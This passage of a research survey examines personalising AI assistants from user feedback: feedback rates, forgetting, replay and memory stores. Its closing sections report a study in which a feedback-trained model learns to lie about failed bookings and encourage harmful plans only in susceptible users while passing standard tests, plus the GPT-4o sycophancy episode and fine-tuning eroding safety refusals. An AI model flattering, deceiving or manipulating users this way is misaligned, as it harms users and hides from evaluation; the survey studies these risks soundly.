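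Later counts of feedback are higher, but they vary widely. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% of users' messages as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. At the 26.5% rate, an office worker would send about 75 messages to produce twenty pieces of usable feedback. If repeated requests and praise count too, feedback made up about 45% of the messages after each conversation's opening request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of the 179 messages after the opening requests, or 92%. Whether a follow-up counts as feedback or as a new request depends largely on the definition, and an assistant has to make the same decision about every message.

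Software also makes mistakes when it looks for feedback. In conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had labelled, a 2024 language model marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 matched the labels. Some of the others were debatable, such as a follow-up question that could have been a new request or a complaint about a missing detail.

### Noise, or one person's taste

Liu and colleagues concluded that this feedback is a noisy guide for training. Some praise rewarded the wrong behaviour, such as when users encouraged a chatbot that had gone along with a harmful request. Complaints had a different problem. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies users had complained about, sometimes using the complaint and sometimes starting again from the original request, and trained small models on the new replies.

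The results depended on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the model Vicuna scored 6.86 after training on WildChat replies that took the complaint into account and 6.38 after training on replies written afresh. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it scored 23.4 after the first kind of training and 28.0 after the second, compared with 26.0 before either kind of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

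Some of the apparent noise may be individual taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training a shared model on this would be a mistake, because most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. The researchers used a language model to classify the feedback in their sample, and kept only the 47.9% classified as applying to everyone making the same request. Much of the feedback they discarded would be useful to a personal assistant.

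The researchers then asked models to use the remaining feedback to improve 1,000 replies from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the user's complaint in 89% of cases when given the complaint and in 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate, because a separate model judged whether each reply was fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The test also covered only repairing the reply the user complained about, which is easier than using the feedback to write a better email a month later.

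The same paper suggests why earlier researchers found feedback unhelpful. The team picked out the cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which reply was better. The model chose the fixed reply in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. In another test, on deliberately damaged replies, Gemini was worse at recognizing fixes it couldn't have made without help. Automatic judges may therefore be most likely to miss the value of feedback that tells a model something new.

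### Training on real people's conversations

RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction), a system Jin and colleagues built at Meta, learns from conversations in two ways. Both begin with a *persona*, a summary of a user's preferences that a language model writes from their past conversations.

- *User-guided rewrites* use complaints. If a user answers a reply with "Could you provide more details?", the model rewrites the reply to include them. The rewrite and the original then form a pair, with the rewrite as the better one.
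- *User-based rewards* work without a complaint. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores each one with the user's persona in view. The highest and lowest scorers form the pair.

In both cases, training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, given the request and the persona.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat and tested it on the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original reply, judging which better suited the user's persona and which the user would prefer overall. The table gives the win rates.

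| Training | Suits the persona | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| User-guided rewrites, with the persona also supplied during the test | 62.5% | 54.9% |

Much of the improvement did not depend on knowing the user. User-based rewards raised the score for suiting the persona by 22.8 points and the overall score by 18.8. Rewards that ignored the persona account for 14.5 and 15.4 of those points, respectively. Knowing the user added the remaining 8.3 and 3.4 points.

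Ten people also compared replies, 50 exchanges each, and preferred the two versions of RLHI to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They were judging replies to other people's requests, so their preferences are better evidence of general quality than of a good fit to the person asking. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its replies in the training data with ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. The users' complaints were therefore about the original replies and may not have applied to the replacements.

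RLHI depended heavily on filtering out bad data. User-guided rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 points with a filter, but by only 2.5 points without one. Jin and colleagues list low-quality requests, harmful feedback and users who contradict themselves among the problems with the data. But the filter relies on a reward model's scores, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that such a filter may also remove some valuable corrections. Losing many would be a serious problem for a personal assistant that gets only twenty corrections a day.

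Jin and colleagues also compared two training sets of similar size, one from 1,268 users who each contributed a few exchanges and one from just 10 users with many conversations each. The larger group consistently produced the better model. This agrees with Barreto and colleagues' bound, which also favours more people over more answers from each. However, both RLHI models were shared and tested on a range of users, so the comparison shows how to build a good starting point for everyone, but not how much one user would gain from another thousand corrections of their own.

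In another test, RLHI raised average accuracy on four sets of maths and science questions from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without giving the right answer. A remark as short as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" was useful because the model could work out the correction.

### Eighteen people and their own search habits

Few experiments have trained a system on one real person's feedback and then tested it on that same person. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) did so with 18 people recruited at a university, who used a browser extension on their own laptops for three weeks. For the first week the extension only recorded how they searched, and for the other two it also offered suggestions.

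A small neural network in the browser predicts the user's next step, such as opening the third result or narrowing the search. A language model, also in the browser, turns the prediction into a suggestion. An accepted suggestion counts as praise and a dismissed one as criticism, and the network updates by the same kind of rule as COACH. The network first trains on old AOL search records, so it starts with a general pattern such as "exploratory" or "lookup".

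The researchers replayed each person's record from the last two weeks, training on the first 80% and testing on the rest. The personal networks predicted 38.7% of the next steps correctly, compared with 31.2% for the better of the two general patterns. The networks did learn from real people's behaviour, but the gain was modest, and predicting what people do next is easier than knowing what would help them.

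Some of the gain may not be personal either. AOL released its records in 2006, and people search differently now. A network trained on the other 17 participants could have learned the newer habits without any data from the person being tested, but the researchers didn't include such a network for comparison.

Participants accepted 36.4% of suggestions, and the average number of searches per session fell from 6.8 to 5.2. Everyone had the suggestions during the same two weeks, and there was no control group. A change in what people were searching for could therefore also explain the shorter sessions.

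### Simulated users are easier to learn from

Simulated users make learning from one person look easier than it is. For example, simulated users preferred PReF's adapted replies 85% of the time, while human volunteers preferred them 67% of the time. The two groups also differed in other ways, but recent comparisons suggest that the gap between simulated and real users is a general problem.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users, on 165 tasks that a user completes with an AI agent's help. The simulated users gave more positive feedback on everything, while people's judgements varied across the eight qualities they rated. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic users, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated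 User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and also found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour. The simulators left out some real behaviours and added unrealistic ones. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

A subtler problem arises when the simulated user and the learner describe tastes in the same way. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, provide unusually clear evidence of it, because they tested one learner with several kinds of simulated feedback. PREFER summarizes product reviews. It groups review sentences into ten topics, keeps a weight for how much the user cares about each, and picks sentences to match. The user rates each summary from 0 to 1, and PREFER then changes each weight $w_k$ according to

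$$w_k' \propto w_k\, e^{\eta\,(f-b)\,z_k}$$

Here $f$ is the rating, $b$ is the user's usual rating, $z_k$ is the share of the summary about topic $k$, and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose durability and price each have a weight of 0.5, and a summary that is 80% about durability gets a rating 0.3 above the usual. With a step size of 1, durability's weight rises to about 0.54 and price's falls to about 0.46.

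Roy and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much worse PREFER's weights score than the user's true weights on a proxy for the user's satisfaction. If the user's preferences stay the same, the limit on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ ratings, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. The proof doesn't guarantee that PREFER's weights approach the true ones.

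In the first test, the simulated user's ratings came from hidden weights on the same ten topics that PREFER uses. Over the last 20 of 100 rounds, PREFER scored 0.398 on how well its chosen sentences matched those weights, compared with 0.101 for a version that never updated. The other tests made the feedback more independent:

- When the target came from a different part of one user's review history, learning raised the average rating by 0.0016 over 100 rounds. PREFER's starting weights were already very close to the target, so it had little left to learn.
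- When the simulated user relied on a separately built set of topics, the rating rose by 0.0047.
- When GPT-5-mini played five different shoppers for 20 rounds, the rating rose by 0.022, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.049.

The first test used a different scale, so the exact drop is unclear, but the gains in the others are tiny for a rating that runs from 0 to 1. PREFER also had 61 human participants, who chose its summaries over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. The researchers gave them a situation to imagine and a summary already adapted to it, so PREFER learned nothing from the participants' feedback.

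SDPO's quick progress over 50 interactions calls for the same caution. The simulated user had three preferences, which amount to three bits of information if each is a choice between two options. The model learning them also came from the same Qwen family as the model playing the user.

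## Whether the system stays stable as it keeps learning

An assistant that retrains on its user's corrections can get worse as it learns. It can do so in four ways:

- *Catastrophic forgetting*: it loses skills or knowledge it had before.
- *Loss of plasticity*: it becomes worse at learning anything new.
- *Over-generalization*: a correction changes its behaviour in situations the correction wasn't about.
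- *Loss of safety training*: harmless training weakens its refusal of dangerous requests.

The office worker would soon notice a curt letter to a client, but might never notice that the system had become less likely to refuse dangerous requests, because they don't make any.

### How new training damages old skills

Forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Training changes those weights to reduce the error on the new examples, even if that makes other skills worse.

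Suppose a simple model sets an email's formality by adding a shared weight to a weight for the type of recipient. It uses 0.5 for colleagues and 0.8 for clients, but the office worker wants 0.1 for colleagues. Standard training lowers the shared weight and the colleague weight by equal amounts.

| Training | Shared weight | Colleague weight | Client weight | Notes to colleagues | Letters to clients |
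|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Notes to colleagues only | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Notes to colleagues and old client letters | 0.37 | −0.27 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Training only on notes to colleagues made the client letters less formal. Adding old client letters prevented this, because the client weight rose to offset the fall in the shared weight.

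### Replaying old examples

Mixing old examples into new training is called *replay*. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on six tasks in a row. Without replay, the model retained 19.3% of its recall on the first task after five further updates. When half of each task's training material came from earlier tasks, it retained 84.8%. The model's general ability to predict text was about the same either way, but with replay it learned each new task less well.

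Developers often lack the original training data, especially for models from other companies. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model can generate a substitute. They gave a small Llama chat model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as the start of a clinical trial report and some Python code. They then trained it on a language for designing computer chips, minimizing

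$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, $L_{\text{replay}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the replayed text have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that movement counts. This method almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Training the Llama model to predict replayed text from another model's public training data caused more forgetting than using no replay at all. A likely reason is that ordinary training on unfamiliar text teaches the model another new task. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the same data worked well.

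*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that replay becomes impractical as a model gains experience, because the model has to rehearse a growing collection of past examples. This is a serious problem for a company's main model, but a much smaller one for a single user's corrections. At 4,000 tokens a day, the office worker would produce about 1.5 million tokens in a year, which is little to train on. The bigger problem for the office worker is that replay preserves outdated preferences along with current ones.

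### Staying close to the original model

A second remedy is to choose training that changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own answers according to whether they are correct. In separate experiments, they trained a language model with 3 billion weights to do maths, answer science questions and use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and found that, at the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

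The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over requests $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\right]$$

In a toy experiment with images of digits and clothes, a curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58% in the toy experiment. Developers can calculate the distance without any data from old tasks, so they could monitor it while a personal model trains.

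Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its original behaviour, as a choice of greeting shows. Suppose the assistant opens notes with "Hi Sam" 50% of the time, "Sam" 20% of the time and "Dear Sam" 30% of the time, and the office worker accepts either of the first two. Reinforcement learning removes "Dear Sam" and, in the ideal case, leaves the others in their original proportions, at 71% and 29%. Imitating a file of old emails that all open with "Sam" would raise that greeting to 100%. Both changes satisfy the office worker, but imitation moves the model much further. Measured from the new behaviour to the old, the divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, for imitation and −ln 0.7, or 0.36, for reinforcement learning.

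Imitation doesn't have to cause more forgetting. In the toy experiment, a model that imitated the correct answers closest to its existing behaviour forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. But a personal assistant's behaviour may have to change a lot. If the office worker really does want "Sam" every time, limiting how much its behaviour can change would slow down the change they asked for.

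### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to keep new knowledge physically apart from old. They replaced one layer of a language model with a *memory layer*, a table of a million slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. They then trained only the slots that a new fact used heavily and that ordinary text seldom used. They gave slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

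where $c(i)$ is how often the new text reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches read the slot.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparison batches. A slot that gets 4% of the new text's reads and appears in 9 comparison batches scores 0.04 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.18. A slot that gets 10% of the reads but appears in every comparison batch scores zero. It probably handles something general, such as grammar, so training doesn't change it.

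The researchers taught 1,000 facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with a LoRA adapter. With the sparse method, which updated only 500 slots at a time, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

The LoRA result matters because most designs for personal models use adapters. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA gave poor protection against forgetting. In one of their tests, it learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Removing an adapter restores the original model, but any damage it has done affects the user while it is switched on.

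Few existing models have memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. Both projects tested models mainly on factual questions, which a memory store can answer by lookup, and neither shows that a taste in prose would fit into a few hundred slots.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which an office worker's edited email doesn't directly supply. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same protection from examples of good work. Their method, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), resembles SDPO, but the model acting as teacher sees an expert's answer instead of a user's complaint. The student writes its own answer without seeing the example, and training moves its predictions towards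 the teacher's.

The teacher works well because it adapts the example to how the model already behaves. On a test of using software tools, the original model succeeded 42% of the time without the example and every time with it in context. With the example, the model's behaviour differed from the original only about half as much as that of a model trained to imitate the examples.

In the next experiment, one model learned three skills in sequence: using tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning. With SDFT, the model kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary imitation, its performance on a skill fell as soon as training moved on. SDFT took about four times as long to train, and it did worse than imitation on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak to learn much from the examples in its context. SDFT also did not eliminate forgetting entirely.

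A longer sequence gave a much worse result for the closely related SDPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, to compare SDPO with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that scores whole answers. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% in maths and GRPO scored 44.7%. By the end, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% it started from, and its tool use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before training. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

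Wang and colleagues blame the detailed feedback that makes SDPO fast. Every token is a training target, so the student also copies the teacher's mistakes and odd formatting. If the teacher is a regularly updated copy of the student, it picks up those errors and they grow. In the worst case, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each update, and the model collapsed to scores near zero after the third stage. In single-task tests, keeping the teacher fixed for ten updates at a time repaired most of the damage from updating it this fast.

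*When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) found that even one of those refreshes, if badly timed, could cause a permanent loss of ability that shorter tests didn't reveal. Its method for timing the refreshes avoided collapse on all four tasks tested.

Long training does not always end in collapse. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), a small model's accuracy on competition maths fell from 55.4% after 100 updates to 51.4% after 400, still slightly better than before training. The share of problems it solved at least once in twelve attempts rose. Still, the SDFT and SDPO results together suggest that learning from a model's own outputs reduces forgetting only while the teacher remains reliable.

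### Whether forgetting is a solved problem

Gwern's proposal for guardian angels depends on continual training, and Gwern considers catastrophic forgetting "largely solved" by a small amount of replay and large models with spare capacity. The claim about replay has good support. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with replay batches a quarter the size of the batches of new data, though they also gave the replay a high weight. *In-Cell Learning* used more replay, with old material making up half its training data, and still lost some recall.

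Gwern also suggests that public text can stand in for the original training data. The chip-design experiment supports this only if developers penalize changes in the model's predictions. Without that penalty, training on such text increased forgetting.

Size alone does not keep a model stable. *TFGN* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion weights that was trained on prose, then Python, then maths, without replay, and afterwards answered a prose prompt with Python code. Stability also depends heavily on how much text a model has already been trained on relative to its size. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, and it could then learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. A similar model trained on 20 tokens per weight had enough capacity for both. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run,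 so the models that are most affordable to personalize may have the least capacity left for new learning.

One person's tastes, however, take up very little of a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights can store at least 16 billion bits. A year of short written corrections contains at most about 168,000 bits, roughly a hundred-thousandth of that. If a personal model forgets how to write to clients, careless training is a more likely cause than a lack of capacity.

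So the claim is reasonable for a few large updates with well-chosen replay. It is less certain for hundreds of small updates from one person's feedback, given the evidence on long self-distillation runs. If developers kept a full log of the user's history, as Gwern proposes, they could regularly discard the adapter, along with any damage that had built up, and train a new one from the original model and the log.

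### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to tell two kinds of object apart, with a new pair for each task. In an earlier version of the study, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves, even though the later tasks were no harder. Some of the network's units had stopped responding to anything and many weights had grown very large, so training could no longer adjust the network effectively. The researchers fixed this by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values.

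Gwern cites this study among the evidence that forgetting is largely solved, but it is mainly about networks losing the ability to learn new tasks, which can happen even when they remember their old ones perfectly.

Researchers have seen related effects in large language models, but not this slow decline over thousands of tasks. Marek and colleagues cite work showing that longer initial training can make a model harder to fine-tune, and they name loss of plasticity as a possible problem for models that learn many tasks in a row, though most of their own experiments added only one task. The weaker learning in *In-Cell Learning* came from replay, which uses part of each update to preserve old tasks, so it could disappear if the replay stopped.

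An email assistant may never run into this problem, because what its user wants in emails to colleagues overlaps heavily with what they want in emails to clients, whereas Dohare and colleagues kept replacing the task. If the decline appeared, the user would notice the assistant needing more and more corrections to learn the same kind of lesson. Training a fresh adapter from the log should fix this, because the new adapter would have none of the old one's worn-out units.

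### Corrections that spread too far

Suppose the office worker tells the assistant "be brief" after reading a draft to a colleague, but means this only for colleagues. Client letters are at particular risk of being shortened too, because they are similar to notes to colleagues but need different treatment. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how each kind of training affected other tasks. Very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. The largest losses were on moderately similar tasks, which were close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. For example, training on maths with SDPO lowered the score on a set of hard science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%.

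SLIFT, the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), tries to settle how far a correction should reach before any training takes place. A language model splits the user's message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. It then gives each point one of three labels:

- *Fix*: any correct answer to the request would have to satisfy this point.
- *Spec*: the point fits the request, but a correct answer could do without it.
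- *Null*: the point gives no reliable guidance about this request.

Suppose the worker asked for a note about a three o'clock meeting and replied to the draft, "It's at three, not four. Keep it short. And can you find me a train to Leeds?" The first sentence is a Fix, the second is a Spec, and the third is a Null because it is a new request.

Feedback labeled as a fix trains one adapter, the *Generalist*, which writes the first draft of everything. A penalty keeps its predictions close to the original model's, so that it learns to follow stated times without changing its style. Feedback labeled as a spec trains a second adapter, the *Specialist*, which takes the request and the Generalist's draft and outputs either an approval or a particular change. If it outputs a change, the Generalist revises the draft once. The Specialist could call for a shorter version of a long note to a colleague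 but approve a client letter as drafted, so "be brief" would never become the default.

The table shows the effect of removing parts of SLIFT from a model with 14 billion weights. MemoryBench tests learning from simulated feedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and for that column the models had trained on feedback from real users.

| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
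| Original model | 49.8 | 65.9 |
| SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 |
| Fixes and Specs train the same adapter | 51.1 | 67.6 |
| Labels assigned without seeing the request | 50.7 | 67.3 |
| Specialist never trained to leave a draft alone | 50.9 | 57.6 |

The last row shows how much harm correcting too readily can do. A Specialist given only examples of drafts that needed changes lowered the IFEval score to eight points below the original model's. When it was also given examples of drafts that needed no changes, it changed fewer than a fifth of the answers on each test. These scores measure overall quality, so they give only indirect evidence that corrections stayed within their proper limits.

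Most of the useful feedback raises the question of scope. When the smaller of the two models labeled the points in the real conversations, 43% were Specs, 19% were Fixes and 38% were Nulls.

SLIFT would need a change before it could serve the office worker. It trains on logs from many people, and its Specialist is instructed not to assume a preference that the request and draft don't reveal. It could learn that notes to colleagues should be short, since that is a common convention, but it would probably discard a user's dislike of exclamation marks, because nothing in a new request would point to it. A personal version would have to treat the user's earlier feedback as evidence while still checking whether each preference applied to the current recipient.

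### Harmless training and safety

A model's refusal to help with dangerous requests depends on the same weights as everything else it does. Ordinary emails contain no such requests, so training on them does nothing to maintain the refusals. Marek and colleagues list safety among the things that fine-tuning can damage. They cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on common, harmless training sets weakened models' safety, although less than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples did.

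Gwern notes that another possible effect is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. A 2026 study suggests that training on helpfulness data alone can cause it. This may matter for personal assistants, since users seldom correct them for being too helpful.

Remedies for forgetting protect a model's safe behavior only if developers apply them to that behavior. When Marek and colleagues' Llama model generated its own replay data, it wrote text like its original training data, and such text need not include any refusals. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adds replay when a model's error on old data rises, but notes that the method can detect only forgetting that shows up in the available data. Both *RL's Razor* and the SDFT experiments measured forgetting with tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, coding and following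 instructions. A model could do well on all of these tests and still have become more willing to help with something dangerous.

Developers could put dangerous requests and the original model's refusals into the replay data, and test after each update whether the model still refuses those requests. Testing is harder for personal models than for shared ones, because a million users would have a million different adapters, each changing every few days. Automatic tests could cover that many, but experts could examine only a small sample by hand.

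### How memory stores decay

Notes avoid most of these problems because they don't change the model's weights. An assistant with a bad note still has all its original skills, and deleting the note undoes the harm. It can also learn its thousandth note as easily as its first. But the notes can get worse over time, and a model that follows them can perform worse than one with no memory.

SLIFT found this when it tested two models with four existing memory systems. On MemoryBench, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 without any memory and between 43.0 and 47.5 with the memory systems. Searching the original exchanges and copying five of them into the context scored 48.8 to 49.0, about the same as no memory. The larger model showed the same pattern. This suggests that turning past exchanges into notes lost or distorted something useful, although the way the systems searched their notes could also be responsible.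 The logs covered many unrelated tasks rather than one person's life, so a memory store about a single user might do better.

Summaries are a particular risk because a system may rewrite them many times. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has an 8% chance of surviving a year of rewrites every working day, about 250 in all. Details that rarely come up are the easiest to drop, but some of them are important. Gwern mentions an agent whose software had summarized its context to save space. The summary left out the user's instruction not to delete their emails, and the agent then deleted them.

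Notes can also contradict each other. The office worker might say "be brief" in March and "give clients the full background" in June. If the software finds only the first note for a client letter, the assistant will leave out the background. If it finds both, the model has to work out that the second is an exception to the first. Merging them into one note solves this if the merged note keeps the exception. Notes also go out of date without anyone contradicting them, and models have done very badly at noticing when an event implies that a preference has changed.

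Keeping the original exchanges alongside the notes would prevent some of this decay. The software could then rebuild a doubtful summary from what the user said, much as it could retrain an adapter from the log. It would also have the date and recipient of each correction, which a short note may leave out.

### How long the tests last

Someone might use an assistant for months or years, but few experiments last nearly that long. SLIFT collected feedback and updated the model only twice. SDPO's test used 1,500 simulated interactions, equal to 75 days of the office worker's corrections. Coco's real users tried it for a week, and the browser extension that learned people's search habits ran for three weeks.

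The number of updates may matter more than the number of days. With 16 corrections per update, the office worker's assistant would reach 100 updates after 80 working days and 400 after 320. In the competition maths experiment, which used a method similar to SDPO, accuracy fell somewhere between the 100th update and the 400th. The longest test of SDPO on one simulated user's preferences stopped before that, after about 94 updates. Maths problems and email style are very different, so the maths result doesn't predict when a personal assistant would begin to decline.

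## Whether a user's approval teaches the right behaviour

An assistant could learn quickly from the office worker, keep all its old skills, and still learn the wrong thing. If the worker approves drafts that clients find curt, the assistant will learn to write curt letters, and faster learning will make this happen sooner. A worse outcome is *sycophancy*, telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their interests.

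The argument for expecting sycophancy from a system that learns from one person's approval has four premises:

1. Feedback measures whether the user approves at the moment they give it.
2. What users approve of can differ from what benefits them.
3. Training for approval finds the cases where the two differ and exploits them.
4. With only one user, nobody else's judgement corrects the result.

### Where approval and benefit differ

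Feedback may measure more than momentary approval, because users can change their minds. An office worker who hears on Friday that Monday's letter annoyed a client can tell the assistant. OpenClaw-RL also learns from error messages and test results, which don't depend on how anyone feels.

The objection is sound when results come quickly and the user sees them, but some results stay hidden. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which a chatbot's flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error and good ones when it falsely said they had a ticket. A real traveller would discover the problem only after giving the good rating.

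Real people's approval can also differ from their benefit, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that questioned them. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the affirming one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

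In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either talked to one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. People who used the affirming chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one did. But they rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

Users could argue that feeling understood is itself a benefit, and that they can judge it better than a researcher can. The gap of 0.19 points is small, and the affirming chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent with others. Approval is probably a fair guide to benefit most of the time, but someone who rates a pleasant conversation as soon as it ends can't take into account how it will later affect their time with friends.

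### Finding the susceptible users

Williams and colleagues also tested whether training would teach a model to exploit such differences. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was learning to lie about bookings and to agree with extreme political opinions. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence when users said they were tempted.

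At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward it, those whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as the original model, probably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

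The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. It does suggest that a very small group would be enough to teach a model to give such replies.

A year of one person's yes-or-no ratings is probably enough to teach a model to flatter, even though it contains at most 7,300 bits, because the model can already flatter and the feedback only has to select that behaviour. Manipulation that unfolds over a long conversation seems harder to learn. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two steps.

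### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

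OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings. Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Users' approval had a clearer role in getting the update through review. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

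The ChatGPT episode is also the best objection to the idea that other people's judgement would protect a user. The ratings came from many people, and the model became sycophantic anyway. If most people enjoy flattery, pooling their ratings won't remove it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, 98% of users gave sensible ratings, but that didn't protect the other 2%.

Using paid annotators protects better against tailored flattery because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. A personal assistant can tailor its flattery because it has a great deal of information about the one user who judges it. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to be worse in models with a separate adapter for each user, though they didn't test this.

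### How memory affects agreement

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies have found that memory worsens sycophancy in many models, including some whose weights never changed in response to the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at US colleges, about 90 messages each. They gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without this material in the context, and measured how often the replies failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile of the user increased the rate of such replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

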